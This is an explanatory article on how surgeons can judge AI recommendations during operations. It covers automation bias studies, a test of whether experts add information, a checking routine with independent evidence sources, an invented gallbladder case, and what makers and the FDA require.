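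When a program receives only the camera image, what the surgeon feels by touch and knows of the patient's history overlaps least with its output, so this is probably the most valuable information to add. Amin and colleagues predict that AI alone will eventually do best if programs keep improving and people don't get better at using them. But a program can't improve in this way for gastric bypass patients if its input never includes the bypass.

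One remedy is to train AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, as Alex Moehring suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. In surgery, a program might monitor the edges of the picture while the surgeon concentrates on the centre.

People may also undervalue a program because they overvalue their own knowledge. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts with AI help gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. Surgeons might differ, but they too have strong reasons to trust their own judgement.

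How often doctors accept an AI program's findings can change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the program flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the program was right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and we can't tell which from the rejection rates alone. Patient deaths didn't change.

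### Broken legs and false exceptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when an expert should overrule a formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Grove and Meehl later reported that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to cases where the experts also had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and still found no evidence in the experts' favour.

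Meehl accepted that there were exceptions, and his best-known example is the broken leg. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes nearly every week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for such a rare event, so anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that "when operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries, a set of research notes). A real "broken leg" exception is rare and obvious, and it almost settles the question. Experts also find many weaker reasons to think a case is special, and these often aren't worth acting on.

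Suppose a program gives the right advice in 90 of 100 operations, and each decision has two options. The surgeon overrules it 20 times. This corrects six of the program's ten errors but replaces good advice with bad in the other 14 operations, so the number of right decisions falls from 90 to 82.

If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the surgeon would have to be right in more than half of the overrides to do more good than harm, but surgical mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Using the earlier values, an unnecessary X-ray counts as 5 units of harm and an injury as 100, so it is worth overruling a "safe" marking to take an X-ray even if only one such override in 15 prevents an injury. To overrule a "danger" marking and cut, the surgeon would need to be at least 95% sure that the spot was safe. Meehl's warning therefore applies much more strongly to exceptions that let the surgeon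 proceed than to those that make the surgeon stop and check.

The gastric bypass is a broken leg in Meehl's sense because someone can confirm it and it clearly and strongly affects which plan will work. A feeling that this patient's tissue is "a bit different" is a much weaker reason to ignore a warning. The feeling may be right, but surgeons can have such feelings in almost any operation.

### How to test whether experts add information

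An expert who is less accurate than a program may still add information. Suppose the outcome depends on one fact that both can use and another that only the expert has. An expert who handles both facts crudely may make more errors than a program that handles the shared fact precisely, but the expert's opinion still contains information about the fact the program lacks.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect this. If the experts add nothing, their prediction, *Ŷ*, should be statistically independent of the outcome, *Y*, among cases with the same inputs, *X*. The test works as follows:

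1. Find pairs of patients with the same recorded inputs, or as close to the same as possible.
2. Count how many errors the experts made on these patients.
3. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. If the real decisions nearly always have fewer errors than the swapped ones, the experts must have used something that the inputs don't contain.

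The researchers applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. They could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure that combines recorded facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

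The table compares the doctors' decisions with a rule that admits everyone above a given score. Sensitivity here is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
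| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The score was more accurate than the doctors overall. But Alur and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of patients, each pair identical on all nine of the score's inputs. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the patient with the bad outcome was the one the doctors had admitted. Guessing would almost never produce this result, so the doctors were probably using information that no program could extract from those nine inputs.

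The doctors' decisions could have affected the outcomes, because urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome and patients can get it more easily once admitted. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting readmissions and deaths within 30 days, and different specialists usually decided on the treatment. The problem is therefore unlikely to explain a result as lopsided as 42 to 2, though it may have contributed.

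The test also doesn't show what the doctors noticed, or that they should overrule the score whenever they disagree with it. Researchers have since tried to identify the patients for whom a doctor's opinion is most useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the patients into seven groups. Within each group, a family of simple programs could hardly tell one patient's risk from another's. A hospital could then ask for the doctor's opinion in the groups where it adds information and rely on the score in the rest. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, report that human judgement can improve predictions in cases that researchers can identify in advance, even when the program is better on average.

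Surgical researchers could use the same approach. For example, they could pair gallbladder operations in which a program gave the same output and check whether surgeons stopped for an X-ray when the anatomy turned out to be unusual. Bile duct injuries are too rare to use as the outcome, but unusual anatomy is common enough for a large hospital to collect some pairs. For patients who had no X-ray, researchers would have to get information about the anatomy from another source, such as an earlier scan.

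### Periop ORACLE: predictions from a distance

The largest of these experiments in surgical patients is Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial at one centre. In *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications*, Fritz, King and colleagues (2024) asked 89 anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists to predict 5,071 patients' chances of death within 30 days of surgery and of kidney injury within seven days. A random half of the assessments came with a machine learning model's predictions.

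| | With the model's predictions | Without them | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Accuracy for death (AUC) | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Accuracy for kidney injury (AUC) | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

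The clinicians' predictions clearly moved closer to the model's but did not become significantly more accurate. As in the radiology experiment, agreement with a program was a poor sign of better judgement.

However, the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Only 98 patients died, so the interval for death is wide, and the result for kidney injury narrowly missed statistical significance. An increase in AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 would be worth having if it were real and led to better care.

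The trial also didn't test what people learn in the operating room. Its clinicians worked in a telemedicine service that reviewed operations remotely while they were under way (protocol, Fritz 2022). They read electronic records, and much of what they saw was probably also available to the model. They couldn't feel the tissue, hear the surgeon or see how anxious the surgical team had become. They agreed fairly well with the model even without seeing its predictions, which is consistent with their having similar information.

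To test whether what the surgeon learns in the operating room improves predictions, researchers could ask the surgeon and a remote clinician to predict complications for the same patients at the end of each operation. They could then measure whether the surgeon's predictions improved on the best predictions based on the records.

### How well surgeons predict complications

Surgeons' predictions of leaks from bowel joins come close to such a test. After removing a piece of bowel, the surgeon usually joins the two ends. If the join leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen and can cause a life-threatening infection. *Cumulative Surgeon Experience and Anastomotic Leakage After Left-Sided and Segmental Colorectal Resection* gives published leak rates of 2.8–30%, depending on where the join is, how the surgeon made it and where the operation took place.

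The prediction matters because the surgeon can act on it. If a low join in the rectum seems likely to leak, the surgeon can bring a loop of bowel out through the skin to keep stool away from the join while it heals. This lowers the leak rate, but the patient needs a bag for some months and then another operation.

*Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* describes two studies, with 274 patients in total, in which surgeons estimated the risk that a patient's surgical join would leak. Their estimated leak rate was about half the true rate, and they did no better than chance at identifying which patients would have a leak. In one of the studies, the surgeons' AUC was 0.4, slightly worse than chance (0.5), while an online calculator's was 0.84.

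These surgeons made their estimates after the operation, when they had handled the bowel, seen how well it bled and tied the stitches. They had the kind of information that a calculator lacks, so the results cast serious doubt on the assumption that such information leads to good predictions.

The studies were small, though, and the calculator's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.00. *External validation of anastomotic leakage risk analysis system* (Er, Özden and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.767 for an online leak calculator tested on 95 patients in Ankara, only six of whom had a leak. Surgeons may also have prevented some leaks by acting on what they felt by touch, redoing a poor join or diverting the bowel in the worst cases. The remaining leaks would then be those that gave no warning, which touch could not have helped predict.

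Surgeons also have little chance to learn from experience which bowel joins will leak. A surgeon who makes 40 joins a year with a leak rate of 5% sees about two leaks a year. These often appear around five days after the operation, when the feel of the tissue is hard to remember. Many of the known risk factors, such as diabetes, male sex, obesity and emergency surgery, are in the patient's record, and a calculator can weigh them consistently.

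The review also covers a study of 2,558 thyroid surgery patients that fits this explanation. Surgeons were better at predicting low blood calcium after the operation, which affected 28.3% of patients, than at predicting lasting damage to the glands that control calcium, which affected 2.5%. However, the data were limited, and the rarer complication may simply be harder to predict.

Surgeons do much better at recognising a leak that has already happened. *Clinical experience of the attending doctor matters* reports a prospective study in which doctors examined patients after bowel surgery and estimated the probability of a leak. Surgeons' estimates had an AUC of 0.95, and junior doctors' estimates had an AUC of 0.87. The patients' condition at assessment did not differ significantly between the two groups, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the surgeons' advantage.

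Both groups tended to overestimate the risk, whereas the surgeons who predicted leaks at the end of the operation had underestimated it. The definition of a leak may also partly explain the high scores, because it relied on whether the patient needed treatment for one. A senior surgeon who suspects a leak can order the scan or second operation that confirms it, while a leak that nobody suspects may heal undetected.

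## How should a surgeon check a recommendation during an operation?

A surgeon may intend to treat a program's output as a suggestion and still follow it when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. This is called over-reliance, or automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also applies the term to failing to act because the system gave no alert. Trained professionals over-rely on programs in experiments, and experience reduces the problem without removing it, so surgeons need a fixed routine as well as good intentions.

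### Experiments on wrong advice

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which Leon and colleagues gave five language models 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. Surgeons judged the written answers, then saw experts' reference answers and could change their minds. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and newly gave it in 2.59%. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had too readily accepted plausible but wrong reasoning. But if most ratings started out favourable, more could move down than up, so the imbalance is weaker evidence than it looks.

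In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (2024), Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues tested an earlier University College London (UCL) program on 24 people. Each person outlined the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, on six still images. The researchers then laid the program's outline over the person's own, and the person could keep or change their drawing. The table gives the average overlap with the reference outline (the Dice score) and the share of images on which the score rose or fell.

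| Group (six people each) | Score alone | Score with the program | Images improved | Images made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 61.1% | 19.4% |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 36.1% | 16.7% |

(For the last two columns, the paper calls the trainee groups "intermediate" and "senior", although it recruited no seniors. The table assumes that these are the junior and intermediate groups.)

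The students gained most and ended with a higher average than the experts. But every group did worse on some images, including the experts on six of their 36. Drawing the sella too large is more dangerous than drawing it too small, because the carotid arteries run just outside it. With the program's help, the students' outlines included less tissue from outside the sella, while the amount in the experts' outlines hardly changed.

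These conditions were favourable, because the team had chosen clear frames and had not deliberately included any wrong advice. People also saw the program's outline straight after drawing their own, so some of the gain may have come from a second try. The counts don't quite match either, since the experts changed 14 outlines but their scores changed on 19 images.

A later online experiment from the same group, *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026), showed clinicians video clips on which the program did progressively worse, except for the last clip. Of the 64 who finished, about half saw only the program's outlines. The rest also received an explanation of the model and a label showing how reliable each outline was. On the clip where the program did best, both groups gave it a median trust of 5 out of 7. On the clip where it did worst, median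 trust was 3.67 without the extra information and 3.00 with it. The extra information helped people distrust poor output, but it did not significantly improve their own outlines on either clip.

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* tested a live version on a realistic physical model. Nineteen neurosurgeons removed a simulated tumour with and without the program, at least two weeks apart. With it, their average technical score rose from 17.32 to 19.79, but their workload score also rose, from 22.26 to 26.42. The preprint attributes the gain to the trainees and describes the experts' performance as stable. Subtracting the scores, though, shows that the four experts improved by about 2 points and the 15 trainees by 2.6, which is little basis for saying that experts benefited less.

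For deliberately wrong advice, the clearest experiment is in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI program. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists were right:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggested rating was right | When it was wrong |
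|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Surgeons might resist wrong suggestions better because they can move the tissue and look again, but they also have less time. Accepting a wrong reading can lead directly to treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

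### What an overlay can hide

Even a correct overlay can cause harm by holding the surgeon's attention while something else goes wrong. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes the same effect in pilots, who kept closer to the planned flight path when they used head-mounted displays but were more likely to miss unexpected critical events.

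*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) looked for the effect in surgery by measuring how often surgeons detected unexpected findings. It concluded, as its title indicates, that enhanced navigation blinded surgeons to them. However, another surgical experiment found that extra mental load had a significant effect on what people missed and the overlay did not. The evidence is thin, since the review found only four papers on overlays in surgery. Those overlays showed navigation data, and coloured outlines from an AI program may have different effects.

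*Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* warns that even a perfectly aligned overlay can distract, and suggests showing guidance beside the surgeon's view. Khan and colleagues partly did this in the first UCL patients by using a second monitor, but its outlines still lay on top of the anatomy.

An overlay can also draw attention to the right place. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) showed 150 surgeons five short clips of bowel surgery. Three contained real injuries to the pancreas or the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. Half of the surgeons, chosen at random, saw the clips with colours added by Eureka, the system that St Mark's has tried in London.

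| Clip | Surgeons who identified the injury with Eureka | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury in a routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% |
| Ureter injury in a difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Pancreas injury | 77.3% | 70.7% |

The gains for the ureter are large, and surgeons with the overlay were no more likely to report injuries in the two clips that had none. But 60% of surgeons who saw the ureter in colour still missed the first injury, and about half missed the second. Only about one in five identified either injury while the harmful movements were happening. The surgeons also knew that some clips contained complications, a warning they would not get during an operation. At least one author is affiliated with Eureka's maker.

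### What operating-room staff expect

Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed operating-room staff about GoNoGoNet and held group discussions with patients for *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*. The abstract gives 22 interviews and eight patients, but the results list 20 staff (ten surgeons, six nurses, two trainees and two engineers) and six patients. The results figures are probably right because the staff breakdown adds up. The 22 may be the number of staff invited, since 20 of 22 matches the reported recruitment rate of 91%.

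One surgeon asked whether colleagues might be "falsely reassured by this technology" and injure a duct while believing they were in the Go zone. Another liked having a warning during an easy operation done almost on autopilot, and called it a "slow-down moment". Others planned to turn the overlay on occasionally to confirm that they were still in the Go zone. This last use is the most worrying because it relies on the program for reassurance, which the first surgeon feared could be false.

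Some surgeons wanted to see only markings with at least 90% confidence. This would make the screen less cluttered, but they would not be able to tell whether an unmarked area was harmless or the program's confidence was too low to mark it. Others preferred a yellow zone for intermediate cases, which would avoid that problem.

### A checking procedure

The table sets out a procedure that would address these risks. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and several steps are only reasoned advice.

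| When | Step | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Learn what the program receives and which cases its tests left out | Reasoned advice |
| Before surgery | Name the facts about this patient that it lacks | Reasoned advice |
| Before surgery | Agree who may call a halt | Reasoned advice |
| At a recommendation | Form an opinion before looking at the output | Experiments have used this order but not compared it with others |
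| At a recommendation | Ask what the output was based on, what it could not include, and whether that would change the action | Reasoned advice |
| If it would | Seek evidence from a different source | Studies of the separate tests, but not as a response to AI |
| Before cutting a duct or vessel | Pause and confirm the view | A before-and-after study of the critical view |
| If doubt remains | Choose a safer operation | Comparisons of past operations |
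| Afterwards | Record any disagreement | Reasoned advice |

Before surgery, the surgeon needs only a few facts about the program, such as that it uses only the camera image and has not been tested on severe inflammation. The UCL team practised on a simulator and had a briefing on the program's limits. Cosma and colleagues recommend that training include examples of false alarms and missed structures, so that surgeons see how the program fails. Staff should also check the picture and the controls before each operation. If the output lags behind the video, an outline shows where a structure was a moment ago.

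The surgeon can name the facts the system lacks at the team's usual briefing. A full medical history would take too long and bury the important points, so the surgeon should mention only facts that could change a step of the operation, such as a duct variant or a recent attack of inflammation. The nurse and the trainee then also know when to doubt the system's output.

Anyone in the room should be able to call a halt. A trainee who sees the instrument enter a red zone may hesitate to correct a senior surgeon, so the team should agree beforehand on a word to use and what it means. It could mean, for example, that nobody cuts, clips or burns anything until the surgeon has explained what they see.

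### Three questions at a recommendation

Where possible, the surgeon should decide what the anatomy looks like before switching the overlay on. The UCL system makes this easy because a foot pedal controls the overlay. The surgeon may still change their mind too readily, but they will have a first opinion to compare with the output and to record later.

The surgeon should first check the image the recommendation is based on. The lens should be clean, no instrument should hide the structure, and the program should be using the current image. The program's accuracy can also depend heavily on how someone obtains the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the program's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe.

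A confidence score helps only if the surgeon knows what it measures. The UCL program averages its probabilities over the area it has already labelled as the sella. The average could therefore be 92% even if one edge of the outline lay over an artery. It also does not account for any structure the program left out.

The surgeon then asks what is known about this patient that the program could not include, and whether it would change the action. Often it would not, and the surgeon continues with the usual checks. A patient's asthma, for example, matters to the anaesthetist but gives no reason to doubt an outline of the bile duct. If the information would change the action, the surgeon needs evidence from a source that is likely to fail for different reasons. Running a second AI program on the same video would not be enough, because the video would still not show a hidden duct.

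### Independent sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the bile ducts | The course of ducts that fill with dye, even under fat | A duct may not fill, or the surgeon may misread the picture |
| Fluorescence | Ducts near the surface, which glow | Thick or inflamed tissue can hide the glow |
| Ultrasound | Ducts, vessels, stones and lumps below the surface | Quality depends on the person holding the probe |
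| Palpation | Hard lumps, pulses and tissue that is stuck | Long instruments blur it, and many robots remove it |
| Known landmark, for navigation | Whether the screen agrees with a structure in plain view | A bony landmark can match even when soft tissue has moved |
| Nerve monitoring | Whether a nerve still makes its muscle respond | Muscle-relaxing drugs or a loose electrode can stop the signal |
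| Rapid pathology | Whether a tissue sample contains tumour | The sample may miss the tumour |
| Second surgeon | Another reading of the same anatomy | Both surgeons may fall for the same illusion |

To X-ray the bile ducts, the surgeon usually makes a small cut in what appears to be the cystic duct, inserts a fine tube and injects dye. If the tube is in the main duct instead, the dye may run down into the gut without filling the ducts inside the liver. The surgeon has then made a small hole in the wrong duct, but this injury is much easier to repair than a duct cut in two.

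It is less clear that taking these X-rays routinely prevents injuries. In 2003 Flum and colleagues found fewer injuries among American Medicare patients whose surgeons had used them. Ten years later, Sheffield and colleagues found a similar link in Texas, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used a method designed to address confounding. The case for an X-ray is stronger when the surgeon needs to know where a particular duct goes, because the dye can show a path that is hidden from the camera.

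In fluorescence imaging, the anaesthetist injects a green dye into a vein. The liver passes it into the bile, and the ducts glow under near-infrared light. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Dip and colleagues found that surgeons identified ducts more often this way than under ordinary light. The test does not require cutting into a duct, but Cosma and colleagues warn that the result depends on the dose, timing, equipment and tissue thickness. A glow is good evidence of a duct, but its absence does not reliably rule one out.

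Ultrasound can reveal more than palpation, as it did in the lung study described earlier. In pituitary surgery, a small Doppler probe can help locate the carotid artery by using ultrasound to detect flowing blood. This would have been a suitable check in the first UCL patient, when the program marked part of an artery as sella. The surgeons routinely used Doppler at that stage anyway.

To check navigation, the surgeon should touch a landmark close to the target, preferably one the team did not use for registration. People do not reliably spot small misalignments by eye, so a measured match is stronger evidence than a screen that looks right.

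A second surgeon's opinion is most useful when they give it before knowing what the first surgeon and the program think. The first surgeon can turn the overlay off and ask, "What do you think this is?" Asking "This is the cystic duct, isn't it?" would probably make it easier for the colleague to agree. One surgeon interviewed by Lia and colleagues proposed that, in teaching operations, the trainee work with the overlay while the supervisor watches the picture without it. This would give the team a second reading throughout the operation.

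### Pausing before the cut

The surgeon should also pause at a fixed point, whether or not the program has given a warning, because a warning that appears when the scissors are already closing may come too late. In gallbladder removal, that point is just before clipping the cystic duct or artery. The surgeon shows the critical view from both sides and asks someone else to confirm it.

In 2021 Mascagni and colleagues compared videos from before and after surgeons adopted a pause of a few seconds at this point. The surgeons achieved the critical view more often afterwards. The study had no separate control group, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer ducts were injured. Even so, the pause is worth taking because it is short and likely to help.

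Evidence on broader safety checklists is mixed. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported fewer deaths and complications after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. Five years later, Urbach and colleagues found no significant improvement after hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. A likely reason is that staff can read out a checklist without checking anything. The pause should therefore require the surgeon to show the anatomy rather than just say "view confirmed."

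Other operations have their own stopping points. In *Critical views for safe surgical phase progression*, Zaletel, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked pituitary surgeons to agree on what a surgeon should see before moving to the next phase. This expert consensus doesn't yet show that patients do better.

### Why a "safe" mark should not replace a check

A danger warning is a reason to pause, but a "safe" mark is never a reason to skip a check the surgeon would otherwise have made. An invented example shows why. In 200 of 10,000 operations, the surgeon plans to cut a dangerous spot. The usual checks catch 90% of these, so 20 patients are injured. A program then examines the same spots, and whenever it warns of danger, a further test settles whether the spot is dangerous. The program's mistakes are unrelated to the surgeon's.

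| How the surgeon uses the program | Injuries if it detects 90% of dangerous spots | Injuries if it detects 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings add to the usual checks | 2 | 8 |
| "Safe" marks replace the usual checks | 20 | 80 |

If warnings only add to the usual checks, a poor program does little harm. At worst, it misses the same spots as the surgeon, and 20 patients are still injured. If "safe" marks replace the checks, the result depends entirely on how well the program detects danger in this kind of tissue, and surgeons often don't know how well it does so in inflamed gallbladders. The middle row assumes that surgeons keep checking as carefully as before. Surgeons who relax because the program is running are partly replacing the checks without having decided to.

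False alarms and delay also harm patients. More time under anaesthetic carries risks, extra tests have their own complications, and staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. Suppose the program wrongly warns about 5% of the 9,800 safe spots. Among spots that have passed the usual checks, it then gives 490 false warnings and 18 correct ones, so only 3.5% of the warnings are right. Using the earlier values of 5 units of harm per X-ray and 100 per injury, taking an X-ray after every warning would cause 2,540 units of harm to prevent 1,800.

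The objection therefore holds against automatic testing, but not against a pause. The surgeon can first relax the traction, clean the lens and look from the other side. If this cleared four in five of the false warnings and none of the correct ones, only 116 patients would need an X-ray, which would cost 580 units. For inflamed tissue, which had a higher starting risk and higher error rates in the earlier example, about 13% of such warnings would be right, so the surgeon could reasonably go straight to the X-ray.

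When bleeding is severe, the surgeon first presses on the bleeding point or packs it with a swab, because waiting would be dangerous. Once the bleeding has slowed, the surgeon has time to check the anatomy before placing a clip, since clipping blindly into a pool of blood can injure a duct.

### Safer options when doubt remains

If the extra evidence doesn't settle the question, the surgeon should choose an operation that doesn't depend on the answer. In a difficult gallbladder removal, this often means taking out the stones and the accessible part of the gallbladder and leaving the part stuck near the ducts, so that the surgeon never has to cut a structure whose identity is uncertain.

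A surgeon who removes only part of the gallbladder usually either leaves the rest open, which makes a temporary bile leak more likely, or sews it shut, which leaves a pouch where new stones can form. In the 675 operations described earlier, bile duct injuries were rarer after partial removal than after conversion to open surgery, though confounding may explain the difference. For a very ill patient, a tube that drains the gallbladder may be enough for now. If nobody present can continue safely, the team can stop and transfer the patient.

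The same reasoning applies in other operations. If a surgeon removing the thyroid loses the nerve signal on the first side, they may postpone the second side, because damage to both nerves can block the patient's airway. A pituitary surgeon can leave a piece of tumour against the carotid artery and treat it later. These choices have drawbacks, so the surgeon should discuss the likely choices with the patient before the operation.

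### Recording disagreements

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking for cases in which the clinician changed from right to wrong. Surgeons could do the same by saying a few words or pressing a button to mark the video, then completing the note after the operation. A log of only the final decisions would not show when a surgeon was right at first but changed to a wrong decision because of the program's recommendation.

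Reviewers should also check a sample of operations in which the surgeon and the program agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Video is useful because surgeons' notes can be unreliable. Cosma and colleagues describe a series of 279 operations in which automated video review documented the critical view better than the surgeons' notes did. Its AUC was only 0.77, however, so a person still has to check the result.

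It can be hard to tell afterwards whether the system was right. If a surgeon stops because of a warning and no injury follows, the warning may have prevented one or been false. An X-ray, a pathology report or a later scan can sometimes settle this, which is another reason to seek independent evidence during the operation.

### A gallbladder removal from start to finish

In this invented case, a 58-year-old man is having his gallbladder removed six weeks after an attack of inflammation. The surgeon is using a program that colours safe zones green and danger zones red. It receives only the camera image, and its developers tested it mainly on mild cases.

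At the briefing, the surgeon names two facts the program lacks. The attack may have left scar tissue around the ducts, and an MRI shows an extra duct from the right side of the liver that joins the others unusually low. The team agrees that anyone may say "stop". The surgeon makes sure an X-ray machine is available and a bile duct specialist can be reached by phone. The patient has already said he would rather keep part of his gallbladder than risk an injury.

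Early in the dissection, a red patch spreads over the tissue the surgeon is about to divide. She stops and withdraws the camera to wipe the lens. The red patch shrinks back towards the main duct, and she looks from the other side and sees nothing unusual. She continues after about 30 seconds.

Half an hour later, she reaches a tube that runs into the gallbladder. She tells the team that it is probably the cystic duct but that scar tissue is hiding the back of it. She switches the overlay back on only after saying this, and the program colours the tube green. The image is clear and current, but the program has no access to the MRI scan, and the extra duct could join at that point, which would change where she can cut. She relaxes the traction and looks from behind, but still can't clear the tissue safely.

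She doesn't want to make a hole in a duct she can't identify, so she injects the dye through the wall of the gallbladder. The X-ray shows the extra duct running into the cystic duct beneath the green patch, where a cut could have severed it. Dense scar fills the space closer to the gallbladder, where she could otherwise cut. She sends the X-ray to the specialist and asks what he sees before telling him her own view. He points out the same duct and advises against dissecting further.

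The surgeon opens the gallbladder, removes the stones, cuts away the free part and sews the rest shut. She leaves a drain, which collects a little bile for four days. The patient goes home with his ducts intact and a small risk of new stones in the remaining pouch.

The surgeon's note records her first opinion, the green patch, the X-ray result and her final decision, with the video time for each. At the next review meeting, her colleagues can count the green patch as an error because the X-ray shows the duct beneath it. They list the red patch as only a probable false alarm because nobody took an X-ray at that point.

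## What must makers disclose about missing inputs, and who is responsible?

Surgeons can check a program's advice properly only if they know what information it receives and which cases its developers left out of the tests. They mostly have to rely on the maker to tell them. For example, a surgeon can see that a camera is connected to the program, but not whether the developers discarded every video of a badly inflamed gallbladder before testing it.

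### What a surgeon needs from the maker

The maker should state which inputs the program needs and how good they must be, which relevant information it does not use, and which patients and conditions its tests did not cover. The surgeon also needs to know what appears on the screen when an input fails. A frozen outline is worse than one that disappears, because it still looks like current advice.

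Some programs can also decline to answer, for example by turning an area grey when smoke hides it. This is useful, but it can make accuracy figures misleading. Suppose a program examines 900 clear images and 100 of bloody or inflamed tissue, and gets 2% of the clear ones and 30% of the others wrong. That is 48 errors, or 4.8%. If it declined to answer on 80 of the difficult images, it would make about 24 errors in 920 answers, or 2.6%. It would still be wrong on 30% of the difficult images it answered, and it would give no help with the other 80. The maker should therefore report how often the program declines, and how accurate it is when it answers, separately for easy and difficult cases.

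A program can decline to make a recommendation only when it detects a problem, such as smoke, so the maker has to disclose in advance the gaps that the program can't detect, such as a gastric bypass missing from its input.

Here is a model statement for an imaginary gallbladder program, with invented figures:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Colours tissue red where experts looking at the same image would probably advise against cutting. No colour does not mean safe to cut. |
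| Required input | Live colour video from a camera on the approved list, with a clean lens and the neck of the gallbladder in view |
| Not used | Scans, X-rays, medical history, drugs, earlier operations, touch or force |
| Tested on | 400 operations with mild or no inflammation, at five hospitals. The program marked 360 of 400 dangerous spots (90%; 95% confidence interval 87–93%). |
| Not tested on | Severe inflammation, known bile duct variants, cirrhosis, earlier stomach or bile duct surgery |
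| If the video stops or lags | All colours disappear and the screen shows "NO INPUT". |
| When it declines | The area turns grey if smoke, blood or blur hides it. It does not turn grey because a duct is hidden under fat or because of anything in the patient's history. |

No maker could list everything its program doesn't use, so the "not used" row should contain the facts most likely to change what the surgeon does. The statement should appear on screen before each operation, since few surgeons will reread the manual.

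### When software counts as a medical device in the US

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. Software is outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor.
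2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that marks anatomy on surgical video fails the first condition because the FDA counts any image acquired for a medical purpose as a medical image, and identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis. Programs that predict low blood pressure from the pressure waveform also fail it, because a waveform is a pattern, while a single reading such as 120/80 is only medical information.

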